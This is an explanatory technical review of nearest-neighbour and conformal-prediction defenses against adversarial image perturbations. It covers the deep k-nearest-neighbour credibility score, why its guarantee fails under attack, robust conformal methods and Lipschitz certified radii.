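# Nearest-neighbour search in deep feature space as an adversarial defense and detector

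## Adversarial images, deep features and nearest neighbours

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label, such as "school bus" or "7". Most classifiers now in use are neural networks, and an attacker can make them return a wrong label by changing an image's pixels slightly, often too faintly for a person to notice. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. One proposed remedy is nearest-neighbour search. The defender stores ordinary images, compares the incoming image with them using vectors computed inside the network, and uses the closest matches to correct the label or flag the image as a possible attack.

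Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the first account of adversarial examples in deep networks. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and succeeded for every network and image they tried. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, random noise strong enough to make the digits hard to read still left about half of them correctly labelled, while deliberate changes more than fifteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the images built against one network also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on different digits. This property, known as transfer, lets an attacker build images against a substitute network and use them on one they have never seen.

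### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker who could change an image without limit could obtain any label, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, and measure the change with a norm. The two most common norms, computed on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, are the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

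In a four-pixel image, changing three pixels by 0.03 each gives an l-infinity size of 0.03 and an l2 size of √(3 × 0.0009), or about 0.052. Changing only one pixel, by 0.05, gives a size of 0.05 on both measures. An l-infinity budget of 0.03 therefore allows only the first change, while an l2 budget of 0.051 allows only the second.

Real images have many more values. A picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. The usual l-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale computers use to store pixels. An attacker who changes every value by the full budget produces a change with an l2 size of about 1.74, over three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Some researchers also rescale the l2 size. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues,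 2019) divides it by the l2 size of the original image, so 0.06 means six per cent of that image's l2 size. Readers therefore need to know the dataset, the norm and the budget to interpret a robustness figure.

Norms also only approximate what people see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), whose definitions most later work shares, acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly. In a small study reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that people correctly classified about 90 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images. The attacks had changed the rest so much that the original labels no longer fitted.

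### How the standard attacks work

Nearly every attack in this literature follows the gradient of the loss function used to train the network. The loss is high when the network's answer is far from the correct label, and the gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in its harmful direction:

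x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the method's success by the way many small changes add up. In a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m, such a step shifts the output by εmn, though no input changes by more than ε. With 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.03, the shift is about 9.

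*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the same move in many small steps and, after each one, clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which works the same way but starts from a random point within the budget. The attacker may restart it many times.

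Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Their attack, usually written CW, looks for the smallest change δ that does the job, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f falls to zero once the network returns the wrong label the attacker wants. A binary search finds a suitable weight c, and a further setting, κ, makes the search continue until the wrong label leads by a chosen margin. With κ at zero the attack stops as soon as the network's answer flips. For nearest-neighbour defenses that detail has consequences, because an image that has only just crossed the network's boundary may still lie among stored images of its true class.

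### Representations, votes and fast search

A neural network is a chain of functions, called layers, each of which computes a new vector from the previous layer's output. That vector is the image's representation at the layer, and the space of all such vectors is the layer's feature space. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) explains that in an object-recognition network, early layers usually detect colours and geometric shapes, later ones combine these into parts of objects, and the last layer outputs the class. Photographs of two dogs may differ at almost every pixel and still have similar representations at a late layer, which is why searches for similar images usually compare features.

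The k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) is a much older and simpler method. It stores labelled examples, finds the k closest to a new input, and returns the majority label. If k is 5 and the neighbours are three cats and two dogs, the answer is "cat". The deep k-nearest-neighbour classifier (DkNN), which Papernot and McDaniel proposed, runs this search at each chosen layer of a network and pools the neighbours' labels.

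The "closest" vectors can be those with the smallest Euclidean distance, which is the l2 norm of the difference between two vectors, or the smallest cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine distance is zero although their Euclidean distance is 5. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) note in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* that the choice doesn't matter when every vector has length one. The squared Euclidean distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle, so both measures rank the neighbours identically.

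Exact search compares the query with every stored vector. With a billion images and 256 numbers per image, a single query takes 256 billion subtractions, so large systems use approximate search, which is faster but sometimes misses a true nearest neighbour. Locality-sensitive hashing, which Papernot and McDaniel use, assigns vectors to buckets with a function that tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket. The system then measures distances only to the vectors in the query's bucket. FAISS, an open-source library from Facebook's AI researchers, can instead group the stored vectors into clusters, search only the clusters nearest the query, and compress the vectors to save memory. Dubey and colleagues report that modern methods of this sort can search billions of images in milliseconds.

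### Two hypotheses behind the defenses

Almost every possible pattern of pixels looks like static. Researchers picture the tiny fraction that could arise naturally as a thin surface, called the image manifold, inside the space of all patterns. Dubey and colleagues hypothesise that adversarial changes push an image off this surface, producing one that no physical process could have created. If so, a defender could undo the attack by moving the image back to the nearest natural images, using a large enough database of them to approximate the surface.

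Some evidence supports the premise. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, report that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. *GeoDetect* (2026), a study of models that process images and text together, finds something similar in feature space, where the representations of attacked images have more of their energy in directions that clean images rarely use. But Stutz and colleagues also computed adversarial examples that stay on an approximation of the manifold. Ordinary attacks leave the manifold because they are not designed to stay on it, and an attacker who knows that the defender is checking for departures has a reason to design one that does.

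A more awkward difficulty is that the features used to measure distance may be unreliable. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how many independent directions of variation there are among the images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class. They found about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, whereas the same measure gives about 10 for natural images of one class. The network's region for "cat" fills nearly the whole space, so almost any image lies close to it. This fits the idea that attacks lead away from natural images, since nearly every direction does. It also casts doubt on nearest-neighbour defenses, because they usually measure distance with features from a network that has this same defect. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that feature distance cannot track visual similarity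 well if two images that look the same have representations belonging to different classes. Only experiments can show whether the neighbours of an attacked image come from its true class.

Papernot and McDaniel base their defense on a separate hypothesis, that the training data will fail to support an adversarial image's wrong label at one or more layers of the network. Suppose a network labels a slightly altered image of a panda as a bus. The image is close to pandas at the input and to buses at the output, so its representation must shift between the two classes somewhere in between. A real bus should have buses as its nearest training neighbours at every layer, while the altered panda should have neighbours of mixed or conflicting classes in at least one.

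The reasoning is sound, but it does not establish at which layer the crossing happens or how visible it will be. If an attacker shifts the representation at the first layer searched, later layers may reveal no conflict. Weak support also does not prove an attack. Papernot and McDaniel treat it as a sign that an input is either adversarial or ambiguous, and an unusual but unmodified photograph can also have few close neighbours.

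### Correcting a label and flagging an input

A defense can use the neighbours to recover the right answer. Dubey and colleagues discard the network's prediction for the incoming image and instead average its predictions for the neighbours. The natural measure of success is accuracy on attacked images, alongside accuracy on clean ones, because replacing an image with its neighbours can lose detail that the network needs.

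Flagging an adversarial image requires less than classifying it correctly, because the defender only has to notice that something is wrong and can then refuse the input or pass it to a person. A detector can fail by missing attacks or by stopping ordinary images, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary images it stops. If a service receives a million ordinary images and a hundred adversarial ones, a detector that catches all hundred at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent also stops 50,000 ordinary images, so only about one alarm in 500 is real.

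The DkNN offers both correction and detection, since it returns a label together with a credibility score for how well the training data support that label. A classifier that gets most attacked images wrong but gives all of them low scores fails at correction, though it may still be useful for detection.

### What the attacker knows

A defense-unaware attack targets the plain network and ignores the neighbour search. A defense that fails against this attack is of little use. Success shows only that changes tuned to the network's output do not incidentally change the neighbours too, since the attack was not designed to change them.

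Partly informed attackers know some of the defense. For example, they may have the network and know that a neighbour search follows, but have a smaller database than the defender's. Testing against such attackers shows how much of the protection depends on a secret, which is useful to a defender who can keep it. A white-box attacker knows everything about the defense. For nearest-neighbour schemes, Sitawarin and Wagner define this as knowing the network's parameters, the stored training examples, k, the distance measure, and the held-out images that the DkNN uses to calibrate its scores. They include the stored examples because these play the same role in a kNN classifier as weights do in a neural network.

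Published labels do not always match these levels. Dubey and colleagues define a gray-box attacker as one with partial information and a black-box attacker as one with none. In their main experiments, the gray-box attack uses the defender's network and the black-box attack uses a smaller one. Both attacks ignore the database search, so both are defense-unaware.

Even a white-box test gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, which Salvatore and colleagues define as the share of test images for which no change within the budget produces a wrong label. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images still labelled correctly. A better attack can only lower that count. A lower limit requires a mathematical proof. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, shows how far the measured value can exceed the true one. It had cut the success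 rate of earlier attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time.

The failure of a gradient attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier can also be mistaken for evidence of robustness. A stored example is either among the k closest or not, so the vote stays constant under most tiny changes to the image and then jumps. A gradient attack applied directly to the vote therefore has no useful gradient to follow, and it fails whether or not the classifier is robust.

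### Adversarial training as the baseline

Researchers usually judge other defenses against adversarial training, which attacks the current network at every training step and then trains it on the resulting images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with FGSM, a one-step attack, and cut a digit classifier's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. However, Mądry and colleagues found that with larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM images learned to handle those images but had no resistance to PGD.

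Their own version poses training as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging permitted change δ to each image x, and the outer part adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the damage. PGD approximates the inner maximum and could miss a worse change. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on single images, the final losses were close together, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better. On MNIST, with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, their network had 89.3 per cent accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, their network had 45.8 per cent accuracy under the strongest attack and 87.3 per cent on clean images, compared with 95.2 per cent on clean images for the same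 architecture with ordinary training.

Both figures for CIFAR-10 have risen since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines the adversarially trained models listed by RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The best of its 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, which include entries up to 2024, has 75.28 per cent robust accuracy and 93.6 per cent clean accuracy. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5 per cent on clean images. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the 30 listed models average 46.69 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255 and 73.12 per cent clean accuracy.

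Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves relating robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to model size and the amount and quality of training data. They concluded that, with the techniques of 2024, larger networks and more data would not be enough to match human performance, even with unlimited computing power.

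## The deep k-nearest-neighbour classifier and what its credibility score guarantees

The deep k-nearest-neighbour classifier (DkNN) can be added to any network after ordinary training because, unlike adversarial training, it does not change the network's weights. It changes only how the defender obtains a prediction from them. For each possible label, it counts how many of the new image's neighbours have a different label, then compares that count with the counts for ordinary images. The comparison comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method with a proven error rate. Much of the DkNN's appeal comes from that proof, so it matters which errors the proof covers.

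### From stored representations to a prediction

Before classifying any new images, Papernot and McDaniel run every training image through the trained network and store each layer's output with the image's label. The early layers of their networks output tens of thousands of numbers per image. At four bytes per number, storing even 10,000 outputs from one layer for each of 60,000 training images takes 2.4 gigabytes, which is one reason they search with locality-sensitive hashing.

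They also set aside a calibration set of labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. It has 750 images each for MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and 850 for GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). Training images wouldn't work because each would be among its own neighbours, and its score would make ordinary new images look strange by comparison.

When a new image x arrives, the classifier takes five steps.

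1. The network processes x and produces one representation at each of its l layers.
2. At each layer λ, a search finds the k training images whose representations are closest to that of x by cosine distance. The labels of these k images, repeats included, form the collection Ω_λ. Papernot and McDaniel use k = 75.
3. For every possible label j, the classifier counts the neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity score:

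   α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|

4. It compares the score with A, the list of nonconformity scores that the calibration images have for their true labels. The share of calibration scores at least as large is the empirical p-value of label j:

   p_j(x) = |{a ∈ A : a ≥ α(x, j)}| / |A|

5. It returns the label with the largest p-value as its prediction. The credibility is that largest p-value, and the confidence is 1 minus the second largest.

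Take a network with three layers, k = 5, and ten calibration images with scores 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. The neighbours of a new image are all cats and dogs, in these numbers:

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours at layer 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Neighbours at layer 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Neighbours at layer 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Neighbours in all | 8 | 7 |
| Nonconformity score of the label | 7 | 8 |
| Calibration scores at least as large | 2 | 1 |
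| Empirical p-value | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The output is "cat", with credibility 0.2 and confidence 0.9. Any third label, such as "bird", matches none of the 15 neighbours and has a p-value of zero. In the last layer, "dog" neighbours outnumber "cat" neighbours four to one, and the network on its own would probably have answered "dog" too. Papernot and McDaniel expect this pattern from an attacked photograph of a cat.

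The example also shows that the prediction is a pooled vote. Since α(x, j) equals kl minus the number of neighbours labelled j, the label with the most neighbours has the lowest nonconformity, and no other label can have a higher p-value. Every layer counts equally, so two early layers can outvote the last one. The calibration set affects the credibility, but it affects the label only when p-values tie. If the calibration score of 7 had been 6, cat and dog would both have had a p-value of 0.1, even though cat would still have had more neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel report that ties are rare in practice, and an implementer can break them by choosing the label with the lowest nonconformity.

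A credibility of 0.2 means that two of the ten calibration images had at least as many neighbours disagreeing with their true label as this image has disagreeing with "cat", not that the image has a 20 per cent chance of being a cat. Most networks instead report a softmax output, which converts the class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so even an image unlike anything in the training data has 100 per cent shared out among the known classes. Papernot and McDaniel note that networks often assign a higher softmax value to an adversarial image's wrong label than to an ordinary image's right one. The p-values have no fixed total, so they can all be low. If the 15 neighbours were five cats, five dogs and five birds, each label would have a nonconformity of 10 and a p-value of zero, and the defender would see that no label fits.

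Credibility is more useful than confidence for spotting attacks because confidence depends only on the second-largest p-value. An image whose two largest p-values are 0.01 and 0 has a confidence of 1, even though its credibility is only 0.01. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on a large majority of inputs and built their evaluation around credibility.

### The guarantee for ordinary images

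Conformal prediction can turn these p-values into a guarantee about false alarms. Its original form required retraining the classifier for every new input, which is impractical for a deep network. Papernot and McDaniel therefore use the inductive version, which uses one fixed calibration set for all inputs.

The theorem needs one assumption, exchangeability. A group of random items is exchangeable if every order in which they could have appeared is equally probable. *DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the joint distribution staying the same under any permutation. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are the cards of a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt affects what remains. For the DkNN, the assumption is that swapping the new image with any calibration image would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Papernot and McDaniel come close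 to ensuring this in their experiments by taking the calibration images from the same test set as the images they evaluate. In a deployed system, a new camera or a change of season can break the assumption even without an attacker.

The standard theorem also uses a slightly different p-value. With n calibration images, of which c have a score at least as large as α(x, j), it is

p⁺_j(x) = (c + 1) / (n + 1)

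The added 1 counts the new image itself. Papernot and McDaniel's formula omits it and gives c/n. In the example, the corrected p-values are 3/11, or 0.27, for cat and 2/11, or 0.18, for dog, so the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.82. The correction also prevents p-values of zero, which would imply that an ordinary image could never score so badly. With ten calibration images, an ordinary new image has up to a 1 in 11 chance of being the strangest of the eleven.

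If the defender rejects every image whose corrected credibility is at most t, they will reject at most a fraction t of ordinary images. The proof has four steps.

1. Put the new image's score for its true label together with the n calibration scores. The p-value p⁺ of the true label is the share of these n + 1 scores that are at least as large as the new image's own.
2. Sort the n + 1 scores from largest to smallest. A score in place m has at least m scores as large as itself, so only the scores in the first t(n + 1) places, rounded down, can have a share of t or less.
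3. By exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 places, with ties broken at random. The probability that the p-value of its true label is t or less is therefore at most t.
4. Credibility is the largest p-value over all labels, so it is never smaller than the p-value of the true label. Whenever the defender rejects the image, the true label's p-value must also be t or less, and the probability of that is at most t.

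With the uncorrected formula and n calibration images, a defender who rejects images with credibility below t will reject less than t + 1/(n + 1) of clean images. At n = 750, the rejection rate can exceed t by less than 0.14 percentage points, so omitting the correction hardly affects Papernot and McDaniel's experiments. With ten calibration images, the excess could reach nine percentage points.

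Conformal guarantees hold for any nonconformity score, as Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) state in their version of the theorem in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*. The DkNN's guarantee therefore holds even if its approximate search misses some true neighbours, provided that it searches for the calibration images' neighbours in the same way. Because the guarantee would also hold for a useless score, it is not evidence that a particular score is useful.

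Boman (2026) points out in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* that the guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Once a defender has fixed one set, the long-run error rate is drawn from a beta distribution. For 750 calibration images and a target of 5 per cent, that distribution has a mean of 4.9 per cent and a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so an unlucky defender could reject 6 per cent of ordinary images indefinitely. Ties between scores lower the error rate. They arise because the DkNN's scores are whole numbers, and in the example the credibility drops straight from 1 to 0.7 when a single neighbour disagrees. Feng and colleagues observe that such ties make conformal methods more conservative than necessary, and they add a little random noise to their own scores to break them.

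The average also covers all classes, so a defender could meet a 5 per cent target overall while rejecting a fifth of the images in some rare class. Boman describes the option of calibrating each class separately, which would prevent this but needs far more data. If 850 calibration images are spread over 43 traffic signs, each sign has about 20, and the smallest corrected p-value possible with 20 images is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent.

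The theorem also does not guarantee that accepted predictions are correct. An ordinary image whose neighbours all belong to one wrong class has a credibility of 1.

### Confidence and prediction sets

Conformal prediction usually returns a set of labels, which is the clearest way to interpret the DkNN's confidence. For an error rate t, the set contains every label whose corrected p-value is above t. By the third step of the proof, the set includes the true label with probability at least 1 − t, a property called coverage. In the example, the set is {cat} at an error rate of 0.2 and {cat, dog} at 0.1. At 0.3 it is empty, because no label has a corrected p-value above 0.3.

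Confidence marks the point at which the label with the second-largest p-value drops out of the set. A p-value measures how unusual the image would be among ordinary images if the label were right. The theorem does not support Papernot and McDaniel's description of the second-largest p-value as the probability that some label other than the prediction is correct, because that probability also depends on how common each class is. Credibility marks the point at which the set becomes empty, so rejecting an image for low credibility is the same as rejecting it because no label is left.

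### Why the guarantee does not cover attacks

Sitawarin and Wagner say the DkNN's credibility score is meant to be low for adversarial examples, so that a defender can easily detect them. The theorem limits how often an ordinary image raises an alarm, but it gives no lower limit on how often an adversarial image does, which a defender under attack needs to know.

The proof fails at its third step because an attacker chooses the image after studying the network and, in the white-box case, the calibration set too. If the attacker designs the image to have a low nonconformity score for a wrong label, its score is no longer equally likely to occupy every place in the sorted list. The calibration images still show accurately how ordinary images score, but they contain no information about the attacker's image.

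The theorem does little to restrict how many attacks a detector stops. Suppose one detector ignores the image and uses a random number as the nonconformity score of every label. It satisfies the theorem, and at a threshold of 0.05 it stops about 5 per cent of ordinary images and 5 per cent of attacks. Another detector might stop 5 per cent of ordinary images and every attack. Both have the same guarantee, so a defender cannot use it to tell which of them is in use.

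In a stronger attack on the DkNN, the attacker picks a stored image of the wrong class as a guide and alters the input until its first-layer representation matches the guide's. All the later representations then match too, so the altered image has the same neighbours and the same credibility as the guide. If the guide's neighbours all share its label, that credibility is 1, and no threshold stops the attack. Experiments are needed to find out whether a small enough change can bring the representations that close together. Papernot and McDaniel tried this attack on their own classifier rather than relying on the theorem.

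An attacker may not need to alter an image to break exchangeability. Searching 10,000 unmodified photographs for one that the classifier gets wrong with high credibility also breaks it, because the attacker has selected the image for its score.

The guarantee has failed for other conformal classifiers under attack. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, attacked an ordinary conformal classifier on CIFAR-10 and reduced its coverage almost to zero with very small perturbations. An attacker can also leave the true label in the prediction set but add so many others that the set is useless. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that searches for the perturbation that adds the most labels.

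### Conformal guarantees under bounded perturbations

In 2021, Gendler and colleagues posed the problem of extending the coverage guarantee to attacked inputs, and researchers have worked on it since. They assume that the original image is exchangeable with the calibration set and that the attacker can change it by no more than a fixed limit ε. They aim to build a robust prediction set, which includes the true label with probability at least 1 − t even after the worst change within that limit.

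Most methods follow the same argument. The defender receives an altered image x′ and knows only that the original x lies within ε of it. For each label, the defender calculates the lowest nonconformity score the label could have anywhere within ε of x′, and keeps the label if that score is no higher than the usual threshold. The original image is within this range, so if the true label would have been kept for x, it is also kept for x′. The robust set therefore contains the true label at least as often as the ordinary set would without an attack.

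If it were proved that no permitted change could alter more than three of the 15 neighbours in the example, the defender would subtract 3 from each score. This would leave 4 for cat, 5 for dog and 12 for bird, with corrected p-values of 0.36, 0.27 and 0.09. At an error rate of 0.2, the robust set would be {cat, dog}, whereas the ordinary set was {cat}. The guarantee requires the extra label, and permitting larger changes or proving a looser bound can add more.

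If a system acts only when the robust set contains a single label, it can act on a wrong label only when the set has missed the true one. The theorem limits how often that happens, with or without an attack within the budget. Robust coverage doesn't detect attacks, however. It makes empty sets unlikely, so a defender who rejected only images with empty robust sets would let through nearly every attack within the budget.

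Finding the lowest possible score is the hard part. Massena and colleagues use networks with a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the network's constant is L₁ and the score's is L₂, an input change of l2 size ε can shift the score by at most L₁ · L₂ · ε. They train networks with L₁ = 1 and use a score with L₂ = 1/(4T), where T is a temperature they choose. If T were 0.1, an input change of size 0.02 could shift the score by at most 0.05. The calculation adds almost nothing to the running time, but it requires a network with a known Lipschitz constant.

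Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. The defender adds random noise to the image many times and averages the results, and the average cannot change quickly from one image to a nearby one. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, an event that happens with probability p around the original image still happens, around any image within l2 distance r, with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

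where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a probability of 0.90 can fall to 0.78 at worst.

Earlier smoothing methods needed up to 10,000 noisy copies per image to return reasonably small sets, which takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, BinCP, needs only about 150 copies on CIFAR-10, because it records only whether each copy's score passes a threshold, which makes the statistical estimate tighter. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduces the number to one with a method called RCP1, which applies the formula to the coverage probability of the whole procedure rather than to each image's score. The defender adds noise once to every calibration image and once to the new image, and calibrates to a stricter target. For 90 per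 cent coverage under attack at the settings above, the target is 96.3 per cent. On 5,000 ImageNet images with a large model, RCP1 took under three minutes, while BinCP with 128 copies took almost six hours to produce sets of comparable size. However, RCP1's sets vary more from one run to the next. Its guarantee also requires fresh noise for each query, because an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break the coverage.

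### The price in larger sets

On ImageNet, with an l2 budget of 0.02 and a coverage target of 90 per cent, the robust sets of Massena and colleagues contained 111 of the 1,000 possible labels on average. In the same comparison, an earlier smoothing method, CAS, returned all 1,000 labels for every image, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless for classification. The smaller sets included the true label 97.4 per cent of the time, well above the target, so part of their size comes from loose bounds. The budget is also small compared with the usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10, which is 25 times as large even though the images are far smaller.

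Massena and colleagues also offer a way to avoid the extra labels. The defender keeps the ordinary sets and uses a separate evaluation set to calculate how far their coverage could fall under attack, for all budgets at once. Massena and colleagues found a mistake similar to overfitting in two earlier papers that published bounds of this kind, and the separate evaluation set corrects it.

Another option is to calibrate on attacked images. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) relates the strength of the attack used in calibration to the coverage at test time, and gives conditions under which coverage stays within chosen tolerances. It also reports that adversarial training makes the prediction sets smaller. This approach requires the defender to anticipate the attack reasonably well, because images attacked in one way may not resemble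 images attacked in another.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) seeks an exact guarantee for a detector of attacks in network traffic. It computes the score only from features that the attacker's changes do not affect, so the attack cannot shift the score. Images have no obvious equivalent of such features, since an attacker who can change every pixel can change anything calculated from the pixels.

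### Limiting the share of successful attacks that pass

The guarantee that a credibility threshold lacks is a limit on how often an attack both changes the prediction and passes the check. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, provide one with a method called ProxC. For a tolerance t, it ensures that

P(the change flips the prediction and the system approves the image) ≤ t

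for every change within the budget. As in the other robust methods, only the unseen original has to be exchangeable with the calibration images, which here need no labels.

ProxC combines a fast check with a slower certificate from randomized smoothing, which proves that no change to an image within the attacker's budget can flip the prediction. The fast check approves an image if the network's score for its predicted label, measured on one noisy copy, is above a threshold. Before deployment, the defender runs the certificate on a few hundred calibration images. Those it certifies cannot lead to a false approval, because no permitted change flips their prediction. The defender then sets the threshold so that the fast check rarely approves noisy copies of the rest. This approval rate must be kept below the tolerance t, because an attacker can make approval more likely than noise alone would.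 With σ = 0.5 and t = 5 per cent, the smoothing formula gives a limit of 2.7 per cent for an l2 budget of 0.14.

At that budget, with a standard ImageNet network, ProxC approved 56 per cent of images, with a false-approval rate of 2.3 per cent. The full certificate approved 70 per cent, but it needed 2,000 passes through the network per image. ProxC needed 51, of which 50 were to choose the label. At a budget of 0.5, ProxC approved only 29 per cent of images. At 0.75, the formula gives a limit of 0.08 per cent, which 500 calibration images are too few to establish.

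The guarantee still limits only the average risk, so the risk for a particular class can exceed t. A prediction also counts as sound if it matches the prediction for the original image, even when both are wrong. And the guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't choose which original images to send, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for vulnerable ones.

### Robust guarantees for neighbour-based scores

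Neighbour-based scores have long been used in conformal prediction. Boman traces them to Shafer and Vovk, who in 2007 divided the distance to the nearest example of the same class by the distance to the nearest example of any other class. Feng and colleagues, who name the DkNN as a forerunner, look for neighbours in the features of a large pretrained image encoder. One of their scores is the rank of the nearest neighbour with the candidate label. If the nearest dog is the fourth-nearest neighbour, "dog" scores 4. Like the DkNN's, their coverage theorem assumes exchangeable images, so it offers no protection against an attacker.

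*Conformal Robust Set Estimation* (2026) uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour as its score, with k just over half the number of stored points. "Robust" in the title means tolerating a small fraction of outliers in the data, which is a different problem from resisting a deliberate change to the test image.

The robust methods have developed separately. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski tested BinCP with three scores, all calculated from the network's class outputs. Experiments by Massena and colleagues and experiments with ProxC also used class outputs, so none of these results show how large robust sets would be with a neighbour-based score.

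Smoothing could in principle be applied directly to the DkNN. BinCP and RCP1 accept any score and don't require access to its calculation, so a count of disagreeing neighbours qualifies. For a three-layer network, BinCP would need 450 searches per image, one at each layer for each of 150 noisy copies, while RCP1 would need three. The network would probably have to be trained on noisy images, as in Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's experiments, because the noise itself could otherwise scatter the neighbours. Credibility could also replace the class score in ProxC's low-compute check, which accepts any rule that becomes stricter as its threshold rises. The DkNN's prediction would then need its own smoothing certificate.

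The Lipschitz method does not suit the DkNN's score, because a tiny change to the image can change a count of neighbours by a whole number. The method works better for a score built from distances to neighbours. If a representation moves by d, its Euclidean distance to each stored example changes by at most d, by the triangle inequality, and so does its distance to the k-th nearest one. If the network's Lipschitz constant is known, there is therefore a provable limit on how far an attacker can shift such a score.

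## Certified bounds for nearest neighbours in feature space

A certificate for a nearest-neighbour classifier, like those ProxC uses, proves that no change within a given budget can flip a particular image's label, whatever attack produces the change. The proof needs only a few distances and a limit on how far the features can move. A conformal guarantee, by contrast, holds only on average over many images.

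### Half the gap between two distances

A Lipschitz network has a known Lipschitz constant L, so for any two images x and x′, with f as the network and distances in the l2 norm,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

If L is 1, the representation never moves further than the image does. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, used such a network to certify a classifier that looks at a single nearest neighbour. (The paper's main proposal is a separate defense with 75 neighbours and no certificate.)

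Let d⁺ be the distance from the image's representation to the nearest stored example of the right class, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest example of any other class. The proof has four steps.

1. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, which moves its representation by at most L‖δ‖.
2. The stored representations stay where they are. By the triangle inequality, the distance to each of them changes by at most L‖δ‖.
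3. The nearest right-class example is now at most d⁺ + L‖δ‖ away, and every wrong-class example is at least d⁻ − L‖δ‖ away.
4. The label therefore cannot change while the first quantity is smaller than the second, which means while

   ‖δ‖ < (d⁻ − d⁺) / (2L)

Suppose the nearest right-class example is 1.0 away and the nearest wrong-class example is 2.6 away. With L = 1, the certified radius is 0.8, since a change of that size could at worst bring both distances to 1.8. With L = 10 and the same distances, the radius is 0.08.

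A defender can't enlarge the radius by rescaling the features. Dividing every feature by ten would reduce L from 10 to 1, but it would also shrink the distances to 0.1 and 0.26, so the radius would still be 0.08. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that a stricter limit on L during training also pulls the classes closer together, so the radius does not necessarily grow as L falls.

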